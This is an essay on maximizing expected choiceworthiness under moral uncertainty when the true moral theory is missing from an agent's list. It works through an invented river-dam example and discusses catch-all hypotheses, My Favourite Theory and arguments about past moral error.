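# Maximizing expected choiceworthiness when the list of moral theories is incomplete

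## Expected choiceworthiness and the list of theories it needs

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness is a rule for people who must act while unsure which moral theory is true. They weigh each theory by how likely they think it is and by how strongly it favours one option over another, then choose the option with the best total. The rule requires a list of theories, and philosophers have mostly asked what to do once the list is given. They have written little about a decision-maker whose list lacks the true theory. Most of the relevant work comes from outside this literature, in studies by economists and philosophers of people who are unaware of some possibilities, and in research on machines that learn what to pursue by watching people.

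*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020), a book-length defence of maximizing expected choiceworthiness, opens with Alice, who has £20. She could spend it on a meal at a pleasant restaurant, or on four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Even if she knows exactly what the money would do in either case, she may not know whether she has to give it away, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. This is moral uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what is right or valuable that would remain if she knew all the empirical facts.

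Some philosophers deny that such uncertainty affects what Alice ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* groups Weatherson, Harman and Hedden as "externalists", who hold that what she ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever she believes about them. An externalist has no use for a list of theories, complete or not. Anyone who rejects externalism needs a way to get from uncertain moral beliefs to a choice.

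### The rule, and a river

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. Choiceworthiness is the overall strength of the reasons for an option according to a moral theory. "Maximize expected choiceworthiness", MEC for short, is the rule of choosing the option with the highest credence-weighted sum of choiceworthiness:

$$EC(A) = C(T_1)\,CW_1(A) + C(T_2)\,CW_2(A) + \dots + C(T_n)\,CW_n(A)$$

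Here $A$ is an option, $C(T_i)$ is the agent's credence in theory $T_i$, and $CW_i(A)$ is the choiceworthiness of $A$ according to $T_i$. The $n$ theories in the sum are the listed theories, meaning those to which the agent has assigned both a credence and values.

In an invented case, a river authority, treated as a single agent, must choose between building a dam, building a small weir and leaving the river alone. It has credence 0.6 in T1, on which only the total benefit to people counts, and credence 0.4 in T2, on which gains and losses to the worst-off count for more. On T2, the losses to the villagers whom the dam would displace therefore weigh heavily.

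| Option | T1 (credence 0.6) | T2 (credence 0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 10 | 5 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 |
| Small weir | 7 | 6 | 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.6 |
| Leave the river alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An authority that follows MEC builds the dam, although the weir is better according to T2. Choosing the dam over the weir gains 3 points according to T1 and loses 1 point according to T2; weighted by credence, that is a gain of 1.8 against a loss of 0.4. (The numbers for the river are made up, and the sums on them are illustrations, not results from the literature.)

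The main argument for maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) is an analogy with uncertainty about facts, where maximizing expected value is the standard approach. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe a woman, Sophie, who is certain that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about which capacities make something a person in the moral sense. If the two kinds of doubt called for different decision rules, she might have to put a great deal of effort into finding out which kind she has before ordering dinner, which MacAskill and colleagues find bizarre. They add that an agent with imprecise credences in moral theories should depart from MEC in the same way she would depart from expected utility theory if her credences about facts were imprecise. It seems natural to infer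 that a sensible way to act when one has overlooked an empirical possibility is at least a candidate for how to act when one has overlooked a moral theory, though this inference depends on how well their analogy holds.

### Putting the theories on one scale

The sum makes sense only if the numbers in it meet two conditions. First, each theory has to supply values on an interval scale, meaning that the ratios between differences carry information, as they do with temperatures in Celsius. A ranking isn't enough. If T1 only ranked the dam above the weir and the weir above doing nothing, then 10, 9.5 and 0 would represent T1 just as well as 10, 7 and 0, and with those numbers the weir wins by 8.1 to 8. Second, there has to be an intertheoretic comparison, which relates the size of value differences under one theory to their size under another. On an interval scale, one may multiply all of a theory's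 values by any positive number $k$, or add a constant $c$ to them, without changing what they represent. Adding $c$ to every T2 value doesn't affect which option wins, because it raises every option's total by the same $0.4c$. But if T2's values are multiplied by $k$, the dam scores $6 + 2k$ and the weir scores $4.2 + 2.4k$, so the weir wins when $k$ exceeds 4.5, and T2 alone doesn't determine $k$. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, accept that where either condition fails, expected choiceworthiness is undefined and the rule doesn't apply.

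An example from *Moral Uncertainty* shows how much MEC's recommendation can depend on the multiplier. Harry is choosing dinner. On what the book calls Ordinary Morality, eating chicken scores 99 and eating vegetarian scores 10. He also has some credence in the view that the welfare of all animals counts equally, which can be reached from Ordinary Morality in two ways. One is to raise animals to the human level, so that chicken scores −9,900 and the vegetarian meal 10. The other is to lower humans to the animal level, so that chicken scores −0.99 and the vegetarian meal 0.001. Both versions rank the vegetarian meal above chicken. But on these figures, MEC favours the vegetarian meal on the first version once Harry's credence in animal equality passes about 0.9%, while on the second his credence must pass about 98.9%.

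Philosophers disagree about whether anything could make one such comparison correct, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the attempts to supply comparisons into three strategies. The "common ground" approach uses something on which two theories agree as the shared unit. For example, someone torn between maximizing welfare and maximizing a mix of welfare and beauty can hold the value of a unit of welfare constant across the two. This works for theories with overlapping values but helps little with pairs such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. Defenders of a "universal scale" hold that every theory places options on a single scale of choiceworthiness. It is unclear why rival theories should share a scale, or what evidence could favor one of two theories that rank all options alike and differ only in the size of the gaps between options.

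The remaining strategy, statistical normalization, rescales the theories to give them equal weight before applying credences. Lockhart's version makes the gap between the best and worst available options the same size for every theory. In the river case, this multiplies T2's values by 10/6, and the dam still has the higher expected choiceworthiness, 9.33 to 8.2. But Lockhart's factor depends on which options are available, so an agent can trade the same two theories off differently from one choice to the next. She can then make a series of choices that is worse than an available alternative according to every theory she takes seriously. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord instead propose equalizing the variance of each theory's values over all possible options.

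Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, uses impossibility results to argue that expected choiceworthiness is undefined, given very minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is, and that other accounts of decision-making under moral uncertainty run into pathologies too. If he is right, MEC fails even for an agent with a complete list. We can therefore ask what an incomplete list does to MEC only if at least the theories on the agent's list can be compared. In the river case they are comparable by stipulation, since a point under T1 is worth a point under T2.

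### Where the list comes from

This report also discusses two other methods, My Favourite Theory and the moral parliament. Under My Favourite Theory, the agent follows the theory in which she has the highest credence and ignores the rest. This requires no comparisons between theories, and in the river case it means following T1 and building the dam. In a moral parliament, imagined delegates represent the theories in proportion to the agent's credence in each, and they bargain and vote on the options. An option is appropriate for the agent if her parliament would endorse it.

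Newberry and Ord (2021) work out the parliament in detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They say that all these methods take the options and the credences "as given", and add in a note that this is built into how philosophers define the problem of moral uncertainty. They make the same assumption for their own proposal, and point out that it spares them from explaining how the parliament is set up or when it holds elections, "as if the Parliament manifests mid-session". Their delegates may propose new options while they negotiate, but there is no similar provision for new theories.

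The definition comes from *Moral Uncertainty*, whose central question is how the options rank for "any given set of credences in moral theories". MacAskill and colleagues suppose that the decision-maker has credence in each of a set of theories T1, T2, T3 and so on. A member of the set can be a complete theory, a partly specified one, or a single consideration, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. But each member has some content, and they don't mention theories that nobody has thought of, either in the introduction, where they set out this framework, or in the conclusion's list of open problems. The closest problem on that list is what a reasonable distribution of credence across moral theories would look like.

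This is a little surprising, because one page later they argue that every past generation committed great wrongs on the basis of false moral views, and that it would be "extremely surprising" if ours were the first with even broadly the correct outlook. A generation's outlook can be badly wrong because nobody has thought of the true theory, or because everybody has but gives it far too little credence. The historical record they cite doesn't show how often each failure occurred. Still, anyone moved by their argument should take seriously the possibility that the list is incomplete.

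Researchers who have applied the framework to artificial agents have kept the assumption. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), on agents that learn by trial and error, treats the credences as "set and fixed". *Accounting for Context* (2026) lets the credences vary with the situation. It defines an "ethical framework" as a pair $\langle T, c \rangle$ of a set of theories and a credence function, and uses an adjustment function that changes the credences but leaves $T$ unchanged.

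The assumption is also built into principles that look too weak to dispute. *Accounting for Context* defines a weak Pareto principle: if every theory in $T$ ranks option $a$ below option $b$, then the overall verdict must rank $a$ below $b$. MacAskill and colleagues rely on a related principle of dominance, which likewise refers only to theories in which the agent has credence. In the river case, T1 and T2 both rank leaving the river alone last, so any method that satisfies weak Pareto will do the same, whatever the credences, even though those are the only two theories considered.

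MEC is not sensitive to how finely the agent divides her list, so long as the variants of a theory assign the same values. Splitting T1 into two halves, for example, replaces 0.6 × 10 with 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 10, which gives the same total. My Favourite Theory is sensitive to the division. Newberry and Ord describe someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten variants, and 10% in ethical egoism, the view that each person ought to pursue their own interests. Under My Favourite Theory, this person should be an egoist, since egoism's 10% exceeds the 9% for each utilitarian variant. Under MEC, the length of a list does not by itself determine whether the list is adequate. The authority also could not be safe by listing every possible theory, because prioritarianism alone (the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is) has infinitely many versions, one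 for each way of fixing how much more.

### Zero credence, no credence and credence in reserve

A theory can fail to affect the authority's decision in more than one way. Suppose someone at a meeting once suggested that the dam would be right because it would add to the king's glory, and everyone found this absurd. The authority considered that theory and gave it credence 0. Suppose also that no one there has ever considered that a river could have moral claims. The authority has no credence in that theory, not even 0. A missing theory is a specific theory that the authority has never considered, and it may be the true one.

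A theory with credence zero adds zero to the total, and a theory that never occurred to anyone adds no term, so MEC ranks the options the same way in either case. An observer who saw only that the authority chose the dam couldn't tell whether it had given a theory credence zero or never thought of it. Economists who study unawareness distinguish the two cases by looking at a wider range of choices. Schipper (2009) calls an event "null" if, roughly, it makes no difference to what a person chooses. When a person gives an event probability zero, the event is null but its negation is not, because she is certain of the negation and will bet on it. When she is unaware of the event, both it and its negation are null. Schipper's result is about events, but extending it to moral theories seems straightforward. The authority would confidently deny that the king's glory settles the matter, but it has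 no view on whether rivers have claims.

The difference matters when someone argues for one of these views. Under the usual Bayesian rule for revising credences, a credence of 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence, so the rule can never lead the authority to give the king's glory any weight. The authority has assigned no credence to the claims of rivers, not even 0, so it has nothing to revise. It would first have to become aware of the possibility, which philosophers and economists call awareness growth, and then decide how much credence to give it.

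The authority might also suspect that its list is incomplete without being able to name what is missing, and set aside some credence for a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the listed theories is true". Some philosophers consider such hypotheses defective because they have no stated content. If the authority reserves 0.1 for the catch-all and shrinks the other credences in proportion, to 0.54 and 0.36, the dam's total becomes 7.2 plus 0.1 times a value that nobody has supplied.

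In the original table, the credences in T1 and T2 add up to 1, which leaves none for a catch-all. The authority may have considered whether it had overlooked a theory and been certain that it hadn't, or nobody may have raised the question. The dam's expected choiceworthiness is 8 in either case.

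## What the rule chooses when the true theory is missing

Suppose the theory that the river authority has never considered, T3, is that a river has moral claims of its own, and that people wrong it when they block its flow. According to T3, the dam scores −40, the small weir −2 and leaving the river alone 0. A point under T3 is again worth a point under T1 or T2 by stipulation. (T3 and the sums on it are invented, like the rest of the case.)

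The authority's sum has no term for T3, so the authority still builds the dam. If T3 is true, building the dam is 40 points worse than leaving the river alone, which is the best option.

Now suppose the authority had considered T3 and given it credence $p$, multiplying its other credences by $(1-p)$ so that they still add up to 1. The dam's total becomes $8(1-p) - 40p$, the weir's becomes $6.6(1-p) - 2p$, and leaving the river alone stays at 0. The weir overtakes the dam when

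$$38p > 1.4(1-p)$$

which happens at a credence of about 3.6%. The 38 is the weir's advantage over the dam according to T3, and the 1.4 is the dam's lead over the weir on the original list. At $p = 0.1$ the dam scores 3.2, the weir 5.74 and leaving the river alone 0. An authority with that credence builds the weir, and if T3 is true it ends up 2 points short of the best option instead of 40.

### The condition for an omission to matter

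The same comparison works for any list. Let $A$ be the option that MEC selects from the listed theories, $B$ a rival option, and $p$ the credence that the agent would give the missing theory $T_m$ if she considered it. If she scales her other credences in proportion, $B$ overtakes $A$ only when

$$p\,[CW_m(B) - CW_m(A)] > (1-p)\,[EC(A) - EC(B)]$$

with $EC$ calculated on the original list. In words, an omission changes the choice only if the missing theory's credence times its value difference outweighs the listed theories' weighted difference the other way. If the weir's advantage according to T3 were 3.8 instead of 38, the authority would need a credence of about 27% before it switched. If the advantage were 380, less than 0.4% would do. So a theory that the agent would have found very implausible can still change what she ought to choose.

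MacAskill and Ord apply this kind of calculation to Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries must give much of their income to fight extreme poverty. They suggest that giving the money matters at least ten times as much if Singer is right as keeping it does if he is wrong. If so, a 10% credence in his view is enough to make keeping the money inappropriate. They call the argument very rough. But on their figures, someone who would give Singer's view 10% credence but has never heard it keeps money that MEC would require her to give away if she had heard it.

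### Why the loss has no bound

For any number $N$, however large, someone could describe a moral theory that gives building the dam $-N$ and leaving the river alone 0. Because that theory isn't on the authority's list, it has no effect on the choice. The authority still builds the dam, and loses $N$ points if the theory is true. Following MEC over a list therefore puts no bound on the loss under a missing theory. This argument assumes that there is no limit to how much can be at stake according to a moral theory, and that the missing theory is comparable with the listed ones.

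If a theory is on the list, there is a limit to how much an agent can lose according to it. An agent who has credence $p$ in the theory and chooses $A$ over $B$ can lose at most $(1-p)/p$ times $A$'s lead over $B$ on the other theories. If the authority gives T3-like theories a credence of 0.1, it will build the dam only if, according to them, the dam is at most 12.6 points worse than the weir and at most 72 points worse than leaving the river alone. The limit rises as credence falls. At a credence of 0.001, the limit relative to the weir is about 1,400 points. At 0 there is no limit, so the possible loss is unbounded under a theory the authority has dismissed outright, just as it is under one it never thought of.

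None of this favours the weir, because there are also possible theories on which the weir scores $-N$ and the dam 0, and the authority has considered those no more than it has considered T3. The argument shows that the authority is exposed to large losses whatever it does, but it gives no reason to prefer one option over another.

Listing as many theories as possible is a natural response to this problem, but it creates a well-known difficulty for MEC. MacAskill and Ord describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. However small that second credence is, the lie's expected choiceworthiness is minus infinity, so under MEC he should let the ten people die. But Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which failing to save them is infinitely wrong, and then MEC gives no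 recommendation. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) raises a similar objection about theories that assign very high stakes to most situations, and proposes other methods under which such theories would not dominate.

MacAskill and Ord reply that expected utility theory has the same problem with infinite heavens, so whatever solves it there will solve it here. They also say Doug should not give absolutism a credence of 0, because no evidence could then raise it. Someone who has never heard of absolutism escapes Doug's problem, but only by luck. Omitting a theory does the most damage when that theory would have dominated the expected choiceworthiness calculation.

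### Harmless and costly omissions

Omitting a theory makes no difference if that theory also ranks the dam first, however it ranks the other two options. The left-hand side of the condition then can't be positive, so no credence in the theory would change the choice.

An omission is also nearly harmless when a listed theory closely resembles the missing one. Suppose the authority has overlooked a version of T2 that gives slightly more weight to the worst-off. If the authority's credence of 0.4 in T2 already reflects how plausible it finds the whole family of similar theories, T2 can replace the missing version with almost no loss.

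Whether two theories are neighbours depends on the choice. MacAskill and Ord compare utilitarianism with "utilitarianism*", which sums the wellbeing of everyone except Richard Nixon. A utilitarian who has never thought of utilitarianism* loses nothing until she faces a choice that affects Nixon. They also describe Singer's view as differing from common-sense morality only in the importance of donating to fight global poverty, so the two views are neighbours for a choice about stealing but far apart for one about giving. An agent therefore can't establish once and for all that her list is good enough. Grant and Quiggin take a similar approach to uncertainty about facts in *Bounded rationality and small worlds* (2008), where they look for conditions under which a decision-maker with limited awareness understands the world well enough to assess a given decision.

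Omissions do harm when the missing theories have high stakes or all favor the same option. T1 and T2 both count only people. If that is why the authority has overlooked the river's claims, it has probably also overlooked theories on which fish or species matter, and most of those would count against the dam too. Suppose there are three such theories, each with T3's values, and the authority would give each a credence of 1.5%. Leaving out any one of them is harmless, because 1.5% is below the 3.6% threshold, but leaving out all three changes the choice, because with their combined credence of 4.5% the weir would win by 6.21 to 5.84. The authority would miss this if it checked candidate theories one at a time.

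If the list were less one-sided, the effects of the omissions might cancel out. A missing theory that gave the dam 40, the weir 2 and leaving the river alone 0 would exactly offset T3 if the authority found the two equally plausible.

### Agreement among the listed theories

T1 and T2 disagree about the dam and the weir, but both rank leaving the river alone last. Agreement among the known theories may not make it likely that the unknown ones agree too.

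The agreement is stronger evidence if the theories reached it independently. Suppose that each theory's verdict is right 80% of the time, and that the authority gave a certain verdict a 50% chance of being right before consulting any theory. If two theories independently reach that verdict, its probability rises to 94%. If the second theory inherits its verdict from the first, the probability is 80%, the same as with one theory, and a hundred more theories that inherited the verdict wouldn't raise it.

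Moral theories are unlikely to be independent in this sense. Philosophers respond to the same predecessors and test their theories against many of the same cases, often revising a theory until it fits verdicts they already accept. In work on whether moral evidence can settle which theory is true, Baumann reports that Derek Parfit and the philosophers called consequentializers claim the main traditions can agree on all the correct verdicts about particular acts. Baumann argues that the traditions would still disagree about why those verdicts are correct, and bases a skeptical argument on this disagreement. Agreement on verdicts also calls for caution because, if theorists reach it partly by adjusting their theories to fit shared verdicts, it mostly reflects the verdicts they shared to begin with.

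In the river case, T1 and T2 agree because both count only people, and an untouched river does nothing for the people in the example. They would agree whether or not rivers have claims, so their agreement is no evidence against T3. The authority can rely on that agreement about as far as it can rely on the assumption that only people count. The agreement is better evidence about missing theories that share this assumption, such as one that gives more weight to future generations.

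### My Favourite Theory and the same omission

An authority that follows My Favourite Theory builds the dam. Adding T3 to the list doesn't change that choice unless T3's credence, $p$, exceeds T1's, which is $0.6(1-p)$ after scaling. This happens when $p$ is above 37.5%.

| Credence in T3 | Choice under MEC | Choice under My Favourite Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.6% | Dam | Dam |
| 3.6% to 37.5% | Small weir | Dam |
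| 37.5% to about 77% | Small weir | Leave the river alone |
| Above about 77% | Leave the river alone | Leave the river alone |

A follower of My Favourite Theory ignores every minority theory, listed or not, including T2, in which she has a credence of 0.4. Her possible loss under a minority theory is unbounded even if she has considered it carefully, so a longer list doesn't help her unless it includes a new favourite. For an agent who follows MEC, each added theory gives some protection against such losses.

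My Favourite Theory is also sensitive to omissions that are harmless under MEC, because it depends on how finely the agent divides her list. If she discovers that her favourite theory has two slightly different versions and splits her credence between them, a rival can become her new favourite, even though both versions still recommend the same option.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, thinks this kind of objection can be answered. The agent can count two theories as one if she is certain she will never face a choice on which they disagree. He also points out that anyone who says one theory has more at stake than another is relying on intertheoretic comparisons, which seem arbitrary to him. In the river case too, if T3 isn't comparable with T1 and T2, the 3.6% threshold is meaningless, and so is any claim that a loss of 40 under T3 is large by the standards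 of the other theories.

Gustafsson nevertheless rejects My Favourite Theory, for a reason that doesn't depend on such comparisons. Suppose an agent is evenly split between two theories and knows that she will soon hear an argument that raises her credence in one of them to 60%. She will then choose between a risky option, worth 5 according to the favoured theory and 1 according to the other, and a safe option, worth 4 according to both. Under My Favourite Theory, she takes the risky option whichever theory the argument favours. Before she hears the argument, that plan has an expected value of 3.4 according to each theory, while always taking the safe option has a value of 4, so she follows a plan that is worse according to every theory she has any credence in.

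Gustafsson shows that normalizing theories by range or variance across the available options leads to the same result. Range normalization only appears to limit the damage from missing theories. Under Lockhart's version, no theory could have more than 10 points at stake in the river case, and the authority would need a credence of about 10.7% in T3 before it preferred the weir. But this limit comes from the choice of units, and if T3 is true the dam wrongs the river just as badly. Gustafsson's test has a related gap, since he compares the plans only according to theories to which the agent gives positive credence.

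### The reply that every method shares the problem

A defender of MEC can say that blaming the rule for T3 is unfair, because no method can use a theory that nobody has supplied. A moral parliament would have no delegate for T3 either. More cautious rules don't reliably help. If the authority minimized its largest possible loss under any listed theory, it would still build the dam, because the dam is at most 1 point worse than the best option and the weir can be 3 points worse. If it instead chose the option with the best worst-case score, it would build the weir, which scores 6 at worst to the dam's 5. But it would do so because of the displaced villagers, so it would avoid T3's large loss only by accident.

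The standard definitions support this reply. MacAskill and colleagues call one option more appropriate than another if a rational and morally conscientious agent with the same options and beliefs would prefer the first. They allow that an appropriate option can be wrong according to the true theory. The same holds for mistakes about facts. A doctor who picks the best drug for the two conditions she knows of hasn't reasoned badly if her patient turns out to have a third that nobody has described yet.

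Greco (2023), in *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, defends probabilistic decision theory in general with a similar reply. He accuses defenders of a rival account, Conviction Narrative Theory, of a double standard, because they fault probabilistic approaches for failing on "grand-world" problems but judge their own account by more manageable ones. The terms come from the statistician Leonard Savage. As *Making decisions in large worlds* explains, a person is in a small world if she can always consider the possible consequences before she acts, and in a large world if she can't deal with some of them until they arise.

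Greco's point is a good answer to someone who wants to replace MEC with another rule that uses the same list. It is a weaker defence of MEC itself, because Savage held that his theory was valid only in small worlds. According to *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, an incomplete set of possible states is incompatible with Savage's small-world theory. If expected utility theory is justified only when the agent has a complete set of possibilities, the analogy between moral and empirical uncertainty justifies MEC only when she has a complete list of theories.

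The reply also takes a narrow view of what the agent has considered. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, observe that people can't control which possibilities they are aware of, but seem to learn when they are more likely to be missing some. The river authority might notice that both of its theories count only people, and that people elsewhere have changed their minds about this. It would then have a reason to doubt that its list is complete, even if it hadn't thought of T3. The authority has considered this reason, but the table has no column for it, so the authority will build the dam regardless.

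## How much credence to hold back for unlisted theories

The river authority can't write down T3, but it can list the possibility that both T1 and T2 are false. Abner Shimony introduced this kind of hypothesis into the philosophy of science in 1970 and called it the catch-all. Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, explains it with the corpuscular and wave theories of light. A nineteenth-century physicist could treat the two as incompatible, but she couldn't be sure that either was true. To compare them with Bayes's theorem, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, she needed a set of hypotheses of which exactly one was true. She could get one by adding the hypothesis that both theories were false.

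*Bayesian Variations* (Vallinder 2018) applies the catch-all to moral epistemology, the study of how people can have reasonable moral beliefs. Vallinder argues that a Bayesian account of moral inquiry must allow for awareness growth, because people often change their views when they encounter a case they had never imagined. His example is Judith Thomson's story of a person who wakes up connected to an unconscious violinist, who will die if she unplugs him. Before hearing the story, most people have no credence at all in the claim that she must stay connected. One way to model such changes is to suppose the agent had a catch-all from the start and later divides it. In Vallinder's weather example, someone who has considered clear and rainy skies also has a "none of the above" option, which she can later split into snow and a smaller catch-all. In the same way, the authority could one day split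 T3 off from "neither T1 nor T2 is true".

If the authority holds back a credence of $h$, it has $0.6(1-h)$ left in T1 and $0.4(1-h)$ in T2, so its credences add up to 1 for any $h$. Vallinder finds that, if moral claims can be true or false, the standard arguments for making credences obey the laws of probability mostly carry over to them.

The catch-all covers both missing theories and the possibility that no moral theory is true, since T1 and T2 are false in either case. If no moral theory is true, no option is better than any other, so this possibility doesn't affect the ranking. If the authority holds back 0.2 and has a credence of 0.05 that no moral theory is true, it has 0.15 left for missing theories.

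### Whether the catch-all can have a probability

Many philosophers think that nobody can sensibly put a number on $h$. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* reconstructs their reasoning. We assign a probability to a hypothesis by asking how well it fits the evidence. A physicist can work out what she should expect to observe if light is a wave, but not what she should expect if light is neither a wave nor a stream of particles. Salmon therefore wrote of the "utter intractability" of the catch-all's probability. The same problem arises for moral theories. The authority can check T1 against its conviction that it would be wrong to flood a village for slightly cheaper electricity, but it can't check "neither T1 nor T2" this way, because that hypothesis doesn't imply anything about whether flooding the village is wrong.

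Steele and Stefánsson reject the catch-all as a general model of unawareness. They object to a catch-all that stands for all the other ways the world might be, because to make sense of it the agent would need a complete set of possibilities from which to subtract the ones she can describe. They doubt that she has access to such a set or even that the idea of one is coherent. They also note that some agents don't suspect they are missing anything, so we shouldn't model them as having a catch-all. Abstractness is not their objection, since they point out that it comes in degrees. A commuter choosing between her bicycle and her car, for example, can give a probability to "some unusual road incident occurs" without listing collisions and swooping magpies.

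If an agent suspects that she has left out some possibilities, Steele and Stefánsson accept a "subjective catch-all" that stands only for those possibilities. In their example, someone planning a trip to the beach gives credence 0.4 to sun, 0.4 to cloud and 0.2 to some kind of weather she hasn't thought of.

De Canson defends the more ambitious catch-all. Orthodox Bayesians treat the space of possibilities as fixed, so they can represent the discovery of a rival theory only if the space already had room for it. She answers the charge that catch-alls are intractable by arguing that people can know a good deal about a proposition without knowing its content. Suppose you receive a wrapped book and the only kinds you can think of are novels and poetry. If the friend who gave it to you loves experimental literature, you have good reason to think that it is something else. The difficulty is also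 not unique to catch-alls. A layperson who hears that the candidates for a theory of fundamental physics are supersymmetry and quantum gravity may understand them no better than "something else". She allows that someone might still produce a better argument against catch-alls.

None of these examples concerns a missing moral theory, and Steele and Stefánsson explicitly take the agent's values as given, so applying either side's argument to moral theories is an extrapolation. The worry about a complete set of possibilities seems less serious for moral theories, at least for MEC. Any theory that MEC can use assigns a number to each option, so in the river case it contributes three numbers, one each for the dam, the weir and leaving the river alone. The authority understands what it would mean for a theory to assign any three numbers to these options, even if it can't imagine the reasons behind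 most such assignments.

De Canson's argument removes an obstacle but does not give a value for $h$. To set $h$, the authority needs evidence about moral theories it has never encountered, comparable to the evidence that the person with the wrapped book has about her friend's taste.

### Evidence from past moral error

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our society is probably committing some grave, large-scale wrong without knowing it. His inductive argument is that nearly every society has oppressed people because of their race, sex, religion or parentage, and many of the oppressors sincerely believed they were right. The Romans thought themselves civilized because they had abolished human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams thinks that we, like them, are aware of our moral progress but don't know how much more we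 need to make. He adds that if a generation ever avoids moral error, its parents' generation will probably have come close, whereas his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

This argument judges the past by present values, but that isn't a serious flaw, because if our values are correct, almost every earlier society was badly wrong, and if they aren't, we are wrong ourselves. The argument is weaker where it assumes that past errors are a fair guide to present ones. People may notice the most glaring wrongs first, in which case fewer or smaller ones remain than we would expect from past errors. Williams also says that he is not a historian and that his account of how wrongdoers saw themselves is largely an impression.

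Even if the sample is fair, it is a sample of wrongful practices rather than missing theories. Williams deliberately includes wrongs that rest on factual mistakes. As an example of a catastrophe his readers have never contemplated, he suggests that each human brain may contain a second, subordinate consciousness that takes orders from the dominant one. If so, there would be hundreds of millions of slaves in America alone. But that would be a discovery about brains, and existing objections to slavery would already apply.

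To derive $h$ from Williams's conclusion, the authority would have to know what share of grave moral errors comes from missing theories. If it is 90% confident that its society is making such an error, and one in ten such errors comes from a missing theory, that supports holding back about 9%. If the share is one in fifty, the amount falls to 1.8%. These figures are invented, and Williams does not estimate the share.

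Williams's disjunctive argument relies on the number of ways a society can go wrong, rather than on history. A society can be wrong about who has moral standing, how to weigh one person's interests against another's, how severely to punish, and how much to give to the poor, among other things. On many of these questions it can err in either direction, for example by punishing too harshly or too leniently. Williams imagines someone who is 95% confident, on each of 15 independent questions, that her society isn't catastrophically wrong. Her confidence that it isn't catastrophically wrong about any of them should be only $0.95^{15}$, or about 46%.

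Most of the possible mistakes Williams lists follow from views philosophers have already defended, such as the view that animals or fetuses have a right to life. A well-read agent will have listed those views, so her credences in the listed theories already reflect her doubts about them. Someone who has read little moral philosophy has more reason to hold credence back, because other people may know of theories that are missing from her list. Williams says only that there is a "non-negligible" chance of a catastrophic error on an issue that nobody has raised.

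One can still adapt the argument to the catch-all by applying it to assumptions that all the listed theories share. T1 and T2 both assume that only people count, that one person's gain can make up for another's loss, and that it doesn't matter how a benefit comes about. If any shared assumption is false, both theories are false. Suppose there are 20 such assumptions and the authority is 99% confident of each. If they are independent, the probability that at least one is false is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%.

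Treating the assumptions as independent is the questionable step. The probability that at least one is false is only 1% if they are either all true or all false, but 20% if at most one of them can be false. So an authority that is 99% confident of each assumption, but has no idea how they are related, can conclude only that the minimum it should hold back is between 1% and 20%.

### Theories that nobody has thought of

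The history of science offers another induction. De Canson quotes Henri Poincaré on theories abandoned after a few years, "the wreckage of one theory piled on the rubble of another". A physicist impressed by this record might be very confident that all current theories are false. In a related argument, the philosopher Kyle Stanford claims that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of serious alternatives that the evidence of the time supported about as well as the accepted theory, and that later scientists accepted some of those alternatives. If today's scientists are no better at exhausting the possibilities, they are probably overlooking some too.

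Stanford's argument is closer to the authority's problem than Williams's is, because it concerns failures to think of a theory. A moral version would need cases in which people's judgments already supported a theory they hadn't thought of, and which their successors rightly came to accept. Scientists can show that a later theory was an improvement by pointing to its better predictions. Vallinder notes that people agree much less about what would count as a successful prediction in ethics, although he thinks Jeremy Bentham's early support for women's rights and for decriminalizing homosexual acts may count in utilitarianism's favour. The moral version also assumes that today's philosophers are about as likely as earlier ones to overlook a good theory. There may be more of them looking, but many have had similar training and may overlook the same things.

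Shimony offers a reason not to give the catch-all nearly all the credence. In *Vindication*, a reply to a critic of his 1970 essay, he restates his tempering condition, that a seriously proposed hypothesis should start with enough probability that an inquiry could end with its acceptance. He thinks scientists should favour serious proposals over hypotheses that nobody has suggested. Otherwise they are in effect doubting that people can make good guesses about the world, which doesn't help them if their goal is knowledge.

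Shimony's defence appeals partly to the past success of scientific institutions, so it is weaker in ethics if moral philosophy has no comparable record. But he also warns that any conclusion about serious proposals in general drawn from the history of inquiry requires "enormous extrapolations". A pessimist who concludes from past failures that nearly all the credence belongs to unlisted moral theories is extrapolating at least as far.

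### Theories that anyone can construct

New moral theories are also easy to produce. *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics* discusses "consequentializing", a recipe for turning almost any moral theory into one that judges acts by their consequences and reaches the same verdicts. For example, if the original theory forbids lying, the new one can count lying as a bad consequence. "Deontologizing" works in the opposite direction. If each listed theory has rivals that match its verdicts, checking it against judgments about right and wrong acts will not single it out.

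Philosophers have doubted that these constructions are serious theories. Robert Nozick dismissed a similar strategy as gimmicky, and Stanford objects to the corresponding recipes in science because scientists wouldn't consider the results real alternatives. *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics* argues that the constructed moral theories aren't worthless, but agrees that naturally arising examples would be better evidence. Its main example is Derek Parfit's long attempt to show that the best versions of three moral traditions agree, though the chapter concedes that one case is a weak basis for an induction.

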